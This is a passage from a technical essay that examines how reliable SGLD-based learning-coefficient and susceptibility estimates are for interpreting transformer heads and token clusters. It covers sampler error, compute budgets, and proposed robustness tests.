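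Tokens with similar traces get similar estimates whether or not those estimates are accurate. If every head's loss observable were replaced with random numbers, a token's vector would contain no information about what the heads do. But two tokens with nearly identical traces would still get nearly identical vectors, because the same random numbers would multiply almost the same losses. Clustering the vectors would find groups of similar tokens, and new random numbers would produce much the same groups. Agreement between similar tokens in one run is therefore not evidence that the susceptibilities are accurate.

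The same caution applies to averages over a category of tokens, such as all the closing brackets in a sample. If each token's estimate has an error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 tokens has an error of 0.001. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is 0.07, and adding more tokens hardly reduces it. An error bar based only on the spread between tokens would not include this shared error, so researchers need to calculate the category's average separately for each chain and compare the results.

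Random error also matters more after researchers remove the largest pattern. In Wang and Murfet's small language model, one principal component (a weighted combination of heads) accounted for 95.75% of the variance in the susceptibilities. The second, which they link to the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, accounted for 2.24%. Sampling noise equal to 2% of the original variance would make up almost half of the variance left after removing the first component. A second component can still be detectable if the noise is spread evenly over many directions, but distances between individual tokens include all of the noise.

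### Chain seeds, training seeds and data samples

Researchers can repeat an estimate in several ways, and each repeat tests a different source of variation.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chain seed | Trained weights and the texts to be scored | Random error of the sampler |
| Training seed | Architecture, data source and sampler settings | Differences between trained models, plus sampler error |
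| Data sample | Trained weights and sampler settings | Dependence on the chosen texts, plus sampler error if the chains are new |

A chain seed normally controls both the injected noise and the order of the batches. Ji and colleagues ran two chains for each head in Pythia-1B but used a single data seed, so both chains had the same batch order. The difference between the chains therefore reflects the injected noise but not the choice of batches. They also compared a component's Fisher trace, which sums the curvature of the loss over all its weights, with its effect on the model's predictions, and repeated this comparison on independent inputs. The Fisher trace does not depend on SGLD, so this repeat is evidence only about the Fisher trace.

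Varying the training seed does not replace varying the chain seed, because the spread across trained models also includes sampling noise. Suppose a head's estimated coefficient has a standard deviation of 3 across training seeds, with one chain per model. If the sampler alone has a standard deviation of 2.8, differences between the models contribute only about 1.1, because the variances add. Running several chains on each of several models separates sampling noise from differences between models.

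Baker and colleagues repeated their principal-component analysis on three additional training runs and reported the sample variance of the components and of each head's contribution to them. These repeats test patterns over thousands of tokens, so they provide little information about the error for any one token. The next section covers whether heads form the same groups across training seeds.

Wang and Murfet used a more varied set of trained models for their bracket task, with 30 networks covering two depths, five random initializations and three orders of the training data. They computed susceptibilities for the same 1,024 bracket sequences in every network, then averaged the values over the three networks that most clearly used one algorithm and the three that most clearly used the other. Averaging over three networks reduces the effect of both sampler error and differences between models,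 but it does not show how large either was.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities to reweight the training examples of a reward model, so that the model would rely less on a response's length and formatting. The model has 9 billion parameters and scores a language model's responses according to human preferences. After retraining, accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 over five training seeds. This is good evidence that the reweighting works. But if all five models were trained with the same example weights, the standard error does not show how much a new sampling run would have changed those weights.

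For single tokens, Gordon and colleagues give no error bars in their main results, and their description of the sampler does not mention rerunning it with new chain seeds. They average over four chains, so they could have calculated a spread, but a spread from four chains is very uncertain. If the chain estimates are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one.

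A more useful test of the existing chains would be to calculate every token's susceptibility from two of the four chains, calculate it again from the other two, and correlate the two lists. The full-model chains would need to be split in the same way. If the correlation is 0.6, the average over all four chains has a reliability of 0.75, meaning that about three quarters of the variance between tokens would recur in new chains. This test would detect the random observables described above, because their values would not agree between the two halves even if the token groups did.

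Baker and colleagues' per-token calculation for one dataset used about 164,000 tokens from only 160 texts, chosen by a single shuffle with seed 0. Tokens from the same text share vocabulary and subject matter, so a new sample of 160 texts could change the results more than you would expect from the token count.

### What a set of estimates costs

The cost has two parts: moving the weights and scoring the tokens. For susceptibilities, the number of SGLD updates is

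updates = chains × steps per chain × (components + 1) × checkpoints

The extra 1 is for the chains in which the whole model moves. At each draw, the program also computes the losses of all the tokens under study, which requires

scoring passes = chains × draws per chain × (components + 1) × checkpoints × texts

Here a scoring pass is one forward pass over one text, which gives the loss of every token in it. Estimating a learning coefficient requires only the first part.

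Pythia-14M has 24 attention heads. With four chains of 5,500 steps, one checkpoint requires 4 × 5,500 × 25 = 550,000 updates. Each update uses 16 texts. Wang and Murfet count a backward pass on a text as three forward passes, so the updates take about as much compute as 26 million forward passes.

The number of forward passes needed for scoring depends on how the 780,000 tokens are spread over texts, because each text needs one pass for each of the 4 × 100 × 25 = 10,000 draws. If the tokens fill whole texts with 1,023 predictions each, there are about 760 texts and scoring takes 7.6 million passes. If every token needs its own text, scoring takes 7.8 billion. Including the passes not used for scoring, the total is between about 34 million and 7.8 billion.

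The formula agrees with the compute that Wang and Murfet report for their small language model. With 16 heads, four chains and 300 draws, there are 20,400 draws per checkpoint. They report around 40 million forward passes per checkpoint, or about 2,000 texts per draw. Training the model took about 15 million forward passes, so measuring one checkpoint took nearly three times as many. Their experiment on reweighting the training data needed susceptibilities for far more tokens and took around 7.7 billion forward passes, about 500 times as many as training.

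| Estimates | Published budget |
|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: susceptibilities to whole datasets, 16 heads and the full model, 29 checkpoints | 10 A100 GPUs for about 20 hours each |
| Wang and Murfet: token susceptibilities at one checkpoint | About 40 million forward passes |
| Gordon and colleagues: token susceptibilities, Pythia-14M | 16 H200 GPUs for up to five days |
| Gordon and colleagues: token susceptibilities, Pythia-1.4B | 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days |

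The first row is about 200 GPU-hours, or 24 minutes per component per checkpoint. Gordon and colleagues did not record their GPU-hours, so their figures give only upper limits, which are 1,920 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 4,800 for Pythia-1.4B.

Sampling every component throughout training takes much more compute. Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLP layers and 154 public checkpoints, which makes 22,176 combinations. Covering all of them would take 7 million updates with two chains of 160 steps each, or 488 million with the chain settings for Pythia-14M, before any token scoring. This gives researchers a strong incentive to use short chains, despite the risk of stopping too early.

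Sampling is feasible on large models when the number of components is small. Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran four chains on their 9-billion-parameter model, with 100 draws per chain and 30 steps between draws. That is 12,000 updates in total, compared with 550,000 for Pythia-14M. Their observables were the model's losses on 3 or 15 parts of a benchmark, so they could use the same chains for all of them. They also found that the training weights from this model reduced bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without new sampling. Ji and colleagues cite work by Urdshals and others that estimated learning coefficients for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

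Wang and Murfet argue that the method needs less compute relative to training as models grow. For a fixed number of components, the compute for susceptibilities grows in proportion to model size, while the compute for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size. But larger models usually have more heads. Pythia-1.4B has 384, and Gordon and colleagues used chains about three times as long for it as for Pythia-14M. Sampling every head would therefore take about 45 times as many updates as for Pythia-14M, each on a much larger model. The argument is also weaker for the Pythia models because they all trained on the same amount of data, so their training compute grew only in proportion to size. Wang and Murfet found that they could leave out many heads and still get similar results, which would reduce the compute needed.

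### The price of higher precision

Halving the random error at a fixed step size takes four times as many effective draws, and so about four times the computation, but leaves the step-size error unchanged. For Pythia-14M, the extra draws would raise the upper limit from 80 to 320 GPU-days.

Halving that error too takes more compute. *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an estimator that runs many independent chains and averages a quantity over their final states. Apart from a logarithmic factor, halving the total error multiplies the compute by 2, 4, 8 or 16, depending on the dataset size, the batch size and the accuracy required. The multiples 2 and 4 apply when the target distribution is so narrow that a single chain is accurate enough. Susceptibilities are covariances, which can't be estimated from a single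 draw, so the multiples for them are 8 and 16. Both require four times as many chains, with twice as many steps per chain if batch noise is small and four times as many if it is large.

These multiples are only a guide for neural networks. Like Paulin and Whalley, Majka and colleagues assume curvature limits that a deep network's loss may not satisfy. They also assume that the measured quantity grows at most linearly with distance, but a quadratic loss grows faster. They warn that the required computation may scale differently for such quantities.

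Spacing the draws farther apart sometimes improves precision with much less computation. At the Pythia-14M settings, doubling the gap from 55 to 110 steps would raise the effective sample size for a squared displacement in a flat direction from about 33 to 65. If every token needs its own text, scoring accounts for nearly all the computation, so the extra updates would add only about 0.3% to the total. If the tokens fill whole texts, the updates account for most of the computation, and the same change would add 78%. Recording more draws from the same steps would increase the computation spent on scoring but add little independent information about the flat directions.

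## Whether groupings of heads and tokens survive changes in the sampler

Researchers have repeated these groupings on newly trained models and on larger ones, and most of the groups reappeared. These repeats used new chains, but they also changed the model, so they do not isolate the effect of the sampler. For token clusters, Gordon and colleagues report one repeat on the same model, in which they set the sampler's inverse temperature nβ to zero and found 288 clusters instead of 510.

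### Heads grouped by their coefficient curves

Wang and colleagues grouped the heads of their two-layer transformer, which has eight heads per layer, by how each head's learning coefficient changed over training. They estimated one curve per head on the ordinary training text and another on GitHub code, joined the two into a single list of numbers, and used a clustering algorithm to group heads with similar lists.

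To interpret the groups, they also sorted the heads by behavior, without using the sampler. They replaced each head's output with its average over the data, a procedure known as mean ablation, and examined the 1,000 predictions that suffered most. Together with the heads' attention patterns, this gave four types:

- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.
- Current-token heads attend to the current token.
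- Induction heads help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- Multigram heads are all the rest. They mostly help predict common combinations of tokens, such as fixed phrases and matching brackets.

In layer 1, the clusters match these types well. All four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair was the two heads that specialize in matching brackets and similar constructions. Wang and colleagues found no obvious difference in behavior between the other two.

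The match is looser in layer 0. With two clusters, one multigram head joined the current-token head and the two previous-token heads, while the other four multigram heads formed the second cluster. With three clusters, the algorithms differed in which head they split off next. The misplaced multigram head had attended to runs of spaces early in training, so its curve may reflect a role it later lost.

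Each layer has only eight heads, which is few for this kind of test. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so a random grouping of the same sizes would single out the two induction heads once in 28 tries on average. The agreement between the four algorithms adds little evidence, because they all used the same estimates. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by eye, after finding that the standard quality scores did not work well with so few curves.

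### Repeats with new training seeds

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different seeds. Each of the four models has one current-token head. Two have two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two have one of each. The researchers then applied the original model's clusters to the new heads, using an algorithm that compares the shapes of curves and ignores their scale.

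The clusters largely carried over, with exceptions in layer 0. In one model, a previous-token head was in the current-token cluster. In another, the current-token head did not separate from the other heads.

This is good evidence that random sampling error didn't produce the groups, because every new model needed its own chains. It is weaker evidence that the groups don't depend on the sampler's settings, because the paper lists a single set (γ = 200 and nβ = 30), and Wang and colleagues say that tuning the sampler matters for the final results.

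Changing the localization strength could regroup the heads even if the estimates had no random error. The table applies the quadratic formula from Ji and colleagues to three invented heads, with nβ = 30. "Steep" directions have a curvature of 100 and "shallow" ones a curvature of 0.1.

| Head | Directions | Estimate at γ = 200 | Estimate at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 steep | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Q | 18 steep, 20 shallow | 8.6 | 16.5 |
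| R | 2 steep, 40 shallow | 1.2 | 16.0 |

Head Q is grouped with P at γ = 200 and with R at γ = 1. Comparing only the shapes of the curves removes a constant multiplier, but the grouping still depends on γ if the mix of steep and shallow directions changes during training.

Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe that their estimates rank heads correctly, but clustering by distance also depends on the gaps between the estimates. If the estimates for three heads changed from 1, 2 and 10 to 1, 9 and 10, their order would stay the same, but the middle head would move from the first head's group to the third's.

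They also tracked each head's Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's curvature over all the head's weights and can be computed without a sampler. It partly separated the same groups, although one induction head could equally have been placed with the multigram heads. At the end of training, ranking the heads by Hessian trace, by learning coefficient or by one kind of ablation gave similar orders.

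The agreement with the Hessian trace supports the groups but not the claim that the estimates measure a volume exponent. If the pull dominates in every direction, the quadratic formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace, so the two measures would rank heads alike even if the true learning coefficients had a different order. At γ = 200 and nβ = 30, the pull dominates in directions with a curvature well below 7.

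### From groups of heads to maps of tokens

Susceptibilities are a second way to group heads, and they can also be used to group tokens. Baker and colleagues built a table for each layer of the same transformer, with one row per token and one column per head. They used 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and looked for the main patterns using principal component analysis.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. It was nearly uniform across heads and separated the starts of words from their endings. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it gave one sign to the induction, previous-token and current-token heads, which Baker and colleagues call the induction circuit, and the opposite sign to all the other heads. This split reappeared in all four training seeds.

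In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) put the heads of both layers into one table. The second component then mainly separated layer 0 from layer 1, although the heads of the induction circuit still had the highest values within their layer. Changing the analysis therefore changed how the heads were grouped by sign, even with the same sampler settings.

The paper's main contribution is a map of the tokens. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and a method called UMAP uses them to place the tokens on a flat map so that close neighbors stay close. Tokens of the same broad kind, such as numbers, word endings or brackets, occupied the same regions. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate body, which the researchers call the "spacing fin". It stayed separate at an intermediate checkpoint when they raised UMAP's number of neighbors from 45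 to 125.

The maps looked similar for all four training seeds. The researchers also measured how much the principal components varied over ten new samples of tokens. These repeats varied the tokens and the training seed, but not the sampler's settings. The settings came from Baker and colleagues, who call sampling quality the method's main limitation and say that the effect of the settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood".

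### How Gordon and colleagues cluster tokens

UMAP can distort distances, so Gordon and colleagues use it only for illustration and cluster the susceptibilities directly. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text and code, for 780,000 in total. Each token has 32 susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. The model has only 24 attention heads, so the 32 evidently include other components, such as MLP layers. Sampling all 32 takes about a third more updates than sampling the heads alone.

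The clustering has six steps:

1. Standardize each column (component) by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Center each row (token) by subtracting the token's mean over all components.
3. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbors. A connection between tokens at distance d has the weight exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from each of the two tokens to its own 45th neighbor.
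4. Pick a starting token at random and rank the tokens around it by personalized PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each token if it keeps returning to the start.
5. Cut the ranking where the conductance is lowest. For a small group, conductance is the share of the group's total connection weight that leads outside.
6. Keep the group if it has at least 20 tokens and covers no more than 99% of the ranked tokens. Set larger groups aside as part of the "main body", and repeat from step 4 until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

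The procedure found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. If none overlap, they cover about 64% of the tokens. Some contain a single token in a particular role, such as the dollar sign that opens a formula. Others contain different tokens with the same role, such as the letters that stand for variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote labels for the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also closely examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of these a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

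### How sampler error enters the clusters

Standardizing cancels any change that multiplies all of a component's susceptibilities by the same number. It does not cancel a change in how much different directions count. Suppose all losses are quadratic and curve along the same directions. Let μᵢ be the curvature of the average loss in direction i of the component's weights, and hᵢ the curvature of one token's loss. The covariance within the component's chain then gives

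χ_xy = −½ · Σᵢ μᵢ·(hᵢ − μᵢ) / (nβ·μᵢ + γ)²

For a given difference between hᵢ and μᵢ, a direction counts most when its curvature is γ/(nβ). This ratio is 10 with the settings Baker and colleagues used and 100 with the settings Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M (γ = 300, nβ = 3).

At the Pythia-14M settings, a direction with a curvature of 100 counts about 250 times as much as one with a curvature of 0.1. If γ is lowered to 1, the shallow direction instead counts about 54 times as much as the steep one. The susceptibilities would then reflect different properties of the tokens' losses than before, and rescaling the columns could not undo this change.

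Standardizing can also magnify random error. Suppose the true susceptibilities have a standard deviation of 10 for one head and 0.1 for another, and the estimates for both have random error with a standard deviation of 1. Error makes up 2% of the total variance in the two columns before standardizing and 50% afterwards, because the second column is almost pure noise and now counts as much as the first.

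Centering the rows increases the share of error again because it removes the largest pattern in the data. In Pythia-14M, that pattern accounts for 71% of the variance, so independent errors that made up 5% of the variance before centering would make up about 17% afterward.

These errors matter because the next step depends on small distances. The table shows three invented tokens with four components each, before and after adding errors of at most 0.4.

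| Token | True values | True distance from A | Estimated values | Estimated distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, −1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | – | 1.0, −1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | – |
| B | 0.8, −0.8, 0.7, −0.7 | 0.40 | 0.4, −0.4, 1.0, −1.0 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.4, −0.4, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7, −0.7, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.45 |

A's nearest neighbor changes from B to C. Such swaps would still be common with 32 components and independent errors whose variance is 5% of each column's. A token at a true squared distance of 2 would appear closer than one at a true squared distance of 1 about a quarter of the time. For comparison, two unrelated tokens would typically have a squared distance of about 19.

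Tokens scored on the same draws share part of their error, so sampling error mostly affects how neighboring tokens are grouped when their losses respond differently to the same changes in the weights.

The connection weights in step 3 stay the same if all distances grow by the same factor. Random error instead adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which blurs the contrast between near and far neighbors. If a token's nearest neighbor has a squared distance of 1 and its 45th has 4, their connections have weights of about 0.78 and 0.37. If error adds 3 to both, the weights become 0.56 and 0.37. (The calculation assumes that σ is the same for all the tokens involved.)

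Wrong neighbors can also hide a real cluster by raising its conductance. If 10% of a cluster's connection weight leads outside and error then replaces 30% of its connections with ones to tokens elsewhere, the conductance rises from 0.10 to 0.37. With enough error, the best cut may include nearly every ranked token, and the procedure would set the whole group aside as main body.

The clustering starts from randomly chosen tokens, so two runs on the same susceptibilities may return different clusters.

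### Patterns in the text or in the model

A cluster could be easy to interpret because the model handles its tokens in the same way, or because the tokens play similar roles in the text. Gordon and colleagues favor the first explanation. They point out that asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics fall into different clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks, so the clusters reflect more than token identity. But a person can make the same distinctions from the surrounding text, so these examples do not show that the model uses separate mechanisms.

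Gordon and colleagues' own theory gives the text a large role. It treats the probabilities of all next tokens in all contexts as one large table and splits this table into "modes", each of which pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations. After a full stop, for example, one mode might contrast contexts that lead to a capitalized word with contexts that lead to a new line. A token's susceptibilities are then

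χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy)·χ_αβ − constant

The sum runs over pairs of modes, α for the context and β for the continuation. The number s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly the pair is present in token y and context x, and depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ holds each component's response to that pair, and depends on the model and the draws.

The equation follows from the linearity of covariance, so it holds for draws from any distribution, including those of a badly tuned sampler. It can't be used to validate the sampler, but it suggests how changing the settings would affect the clusters. The text's part of the sum would stay the same while the responses changed. Clusters would merge if the response separating them became weak, and split if a new response became strong.

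According to the theory, tokens cluster because those with similar profiles s_αβ have similar susceptibilities. But in the coordinates that Gordon and colleagues use, the full profiles of two tokens in different contexts are always perpendicular, however similar the contexts seem. Their susceptibilities can be close only if the responses to the modes on which they differ are small or cancel. Whether this happens has to be tested empirically, and the result may depend on the sampler's settings.

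Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders from three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. They sampled up to 30 tokens per cluster and counted a match if one feature was unusually active on at least 80% of those tokens.

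By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a matching feature. Most of the matched features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. These matches are useful outside evidence because autoencoders do not depend on Langevin sampling.

The 50.8% match rate does not show whether the clusters reflect the text or the model, since both methods could detect the same patterns in the text. A control would apply the matching rule to groups built from the text alone, such as all commas that follow an email address. If about half of those groups also matched, the 50.8% rate would be weak evidence about the model's mechanisms. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the rate because their method assigns each token to only one cluster, although several features can be active on one token.

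### Persistence in larger models

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models and built a neighbor graph for each model. In every graph, the original 510 clusters had a conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

This indirectly repeats the test with fresh chains. Sampling for the two largest models also used a higher inverse temperature than for Pythia-14M (nβ = 10 instead of 3). So the clusters are unlikely to be an artifact of one set of chains.

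However, random sets are a weak baseline. A set of all the closing brackets in the sample would probably also have a conductance below 1, even if the susceptibilities carried no information about individual components. All the models also learned from the same dataset, so clusters that reflect text patterns should persist. A stricter baseline would use random sets with the same mix of tokens as each cluster. If the original clusters had lower conductance than these sets, they would at least reflect how the tokens are used.

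When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models directly, they found fewer groups.

| Model | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

These clusters were also easy to interpret, and most showed patterns already present in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the numbers are smaller because sampling is harder in larger models, distances are noisier when each token has more values, and larger models respond to more patterns at once.

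Random error in each susceptibility probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because Pythia-14M probably has the noisiest estimates of the six models, at least if preconditioning affects them all similarly. The number of components cannot fully explain it either, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 components but differ by more than 100 clusters. Large models may have many components that barely respond to the tokens, and standardizing would give the noise in those components as much weight as the responses of the others.

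### Sampling without the loss

The repeat with nβ = 0 tests what the loss contributes to the sampling. Without the loss term, the draws come from a Gaussian around the trained parameters, and only the pull toward those parameters limits how far the draws spread. If the clusters stayed the same, they would not depend on the posterior that the method is supposed to explore.

| Pythia-14M | Usual sampling (nβ = 3) | Gaussian baseline (nβ = 0) |
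|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 tokens | 567 tokens |
| Share of tokens covered, if clusters do not overlap | 64% | 21% |
| Average diversity of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

The baseline also missed some finer distinctions, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. In web pages, the marks that begin closing tags still formed a cluster, but those that begin opening tags did not. The baseline susceptibilities were more alike across components, and for each component they had a low to moderate correlation with those from the posterior. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the posterior contributes information that random noise around the weights does not.

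The quadratic formula suggests that this contribution may be to reduce the weight of the steepest directions. Compared with the baseline, the usual sampler at nβ = 3 reduces the weight of a direction with curvature 10 by 17%, with curvature 100 by 75% and with curvature 1,000 by 99%. If movement along the steepest directions raises the loss on many tokens at once, it could hide the differences between components, which would fit the higher correlations in the baseline.

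The low correlation between the two sets is harder to interpret, because two noisy measurements of the same quantity also correlate imperfectly. If 60% of the variance in each set were true signal and the rest independent error, the correlation would be 0.6 even if the loss made no difference. Repeating the usual sampling with new chain seeds would show how much of the difference is noise.

The baseline also differs from the usual sampler in how far each weight moves. A closer comparison would draw from a Gaussian that gives each weight the same variance as the usual sampler does. That would separate the effect of the loss's detailed shape from the effect of moving sensitive weights less.

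Gordon and colleagues compare the number, size and diversity of the clusters but do not measure how closely the two sets match in membership. Most of the 288 baseline clusters could be among the original 510, or they could group the tokens differently.

### A direct test of the sampler

Gordon and colleagues report that their results are robust to reasonable changes in the clustering settings, such as the number of neighbors. A test of the sampler would recompute the susceptibilities while keeping those settings, the trained model and the tokens fixed. Repeating the test several times would separate the possible causes of any disagreement between the groupings.

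| Repeat | What low agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| New starting tokens for the clustering, same susceptibilities | The clustering procedure itself is unstable |
| New chain seeds | Random sampling error affects the clusters |
| Half the step size, with twice as many steps between draws | Step-size error affects the clusters |
| γ or nβ three times higher or lower | The clusters depend on which directions the settings emphasize |

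The first row repeats the clustering on the same data, so its agreement is the highest that can be expected after any change to the sampler. Agreement under new chain seeds is the reference for the changes of settings. A score at a different γ would have to fall clearly below that reference to be evidence that the groupings depend on γ.

A suitable overall score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two clusterings by counting pairs of tokens:

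ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, E is the number expected if cluster labels were shuffled at random, and M is the average number of same-cluster pairs in the two runs. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without the correction for chance, the score would be misleading, because two unrelated sets of 500 equally large clusters would agree on 99.6% of all pairs. Most pairs would be in different clusters in both runs.

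The procedure leaves many tokens without a cluster, so the researchers should compute the index only for tokens that have a cluster in both runs and report how many there are. Large clusters also dominate the index. The cluster of prepositions has 7,071 tokens and about 25 million pairs, while a cluster of underscores has 71 tokens and 2,485 pairs. A separate score for each cluster would show whether the small ones survive. This score could be the number of tokens a cluster shares with its best match in the other run, divided by the number of tokens in at least one of the two clusters.

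The scores should also distinguish splits from reshuffling, because the theory of modes predicts that changing the settings will merge and split clusters. If every cluster split in half, the adjusted Rand index would fall to about 0.67, even though no tokens from different clusters had mixed. The share of each new cluster that comes from a single old cluster would still be 100%.

Tokens with similar losses stay together in any run, so high agreement would not be enough to show that the clusters reflect the components. The researchers could run a control on the existing chains if they kept the loss of every token at every draw. They would compute the covariance between a component's loss observable from one chain and the tokens' losses from another, using only draws after both chains had settled. The true covariance is zero because the chains are independent. If clustering these values still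 produced most of the original clusters, the groups would come from similarities between the tokens' losses and would provide little evidence about what each component does.

The same approach would work for the 16 heads of the small transformer, where sampling takes much less compute. Researchers could recompute the coefficient curves at several values of γ and nβ and check whether the induction heads still form their own cluster. Each layer has only eight heads, so one head changing groups would lower the index considerably. Reporting which heads move, and at which settings, would be more informative.
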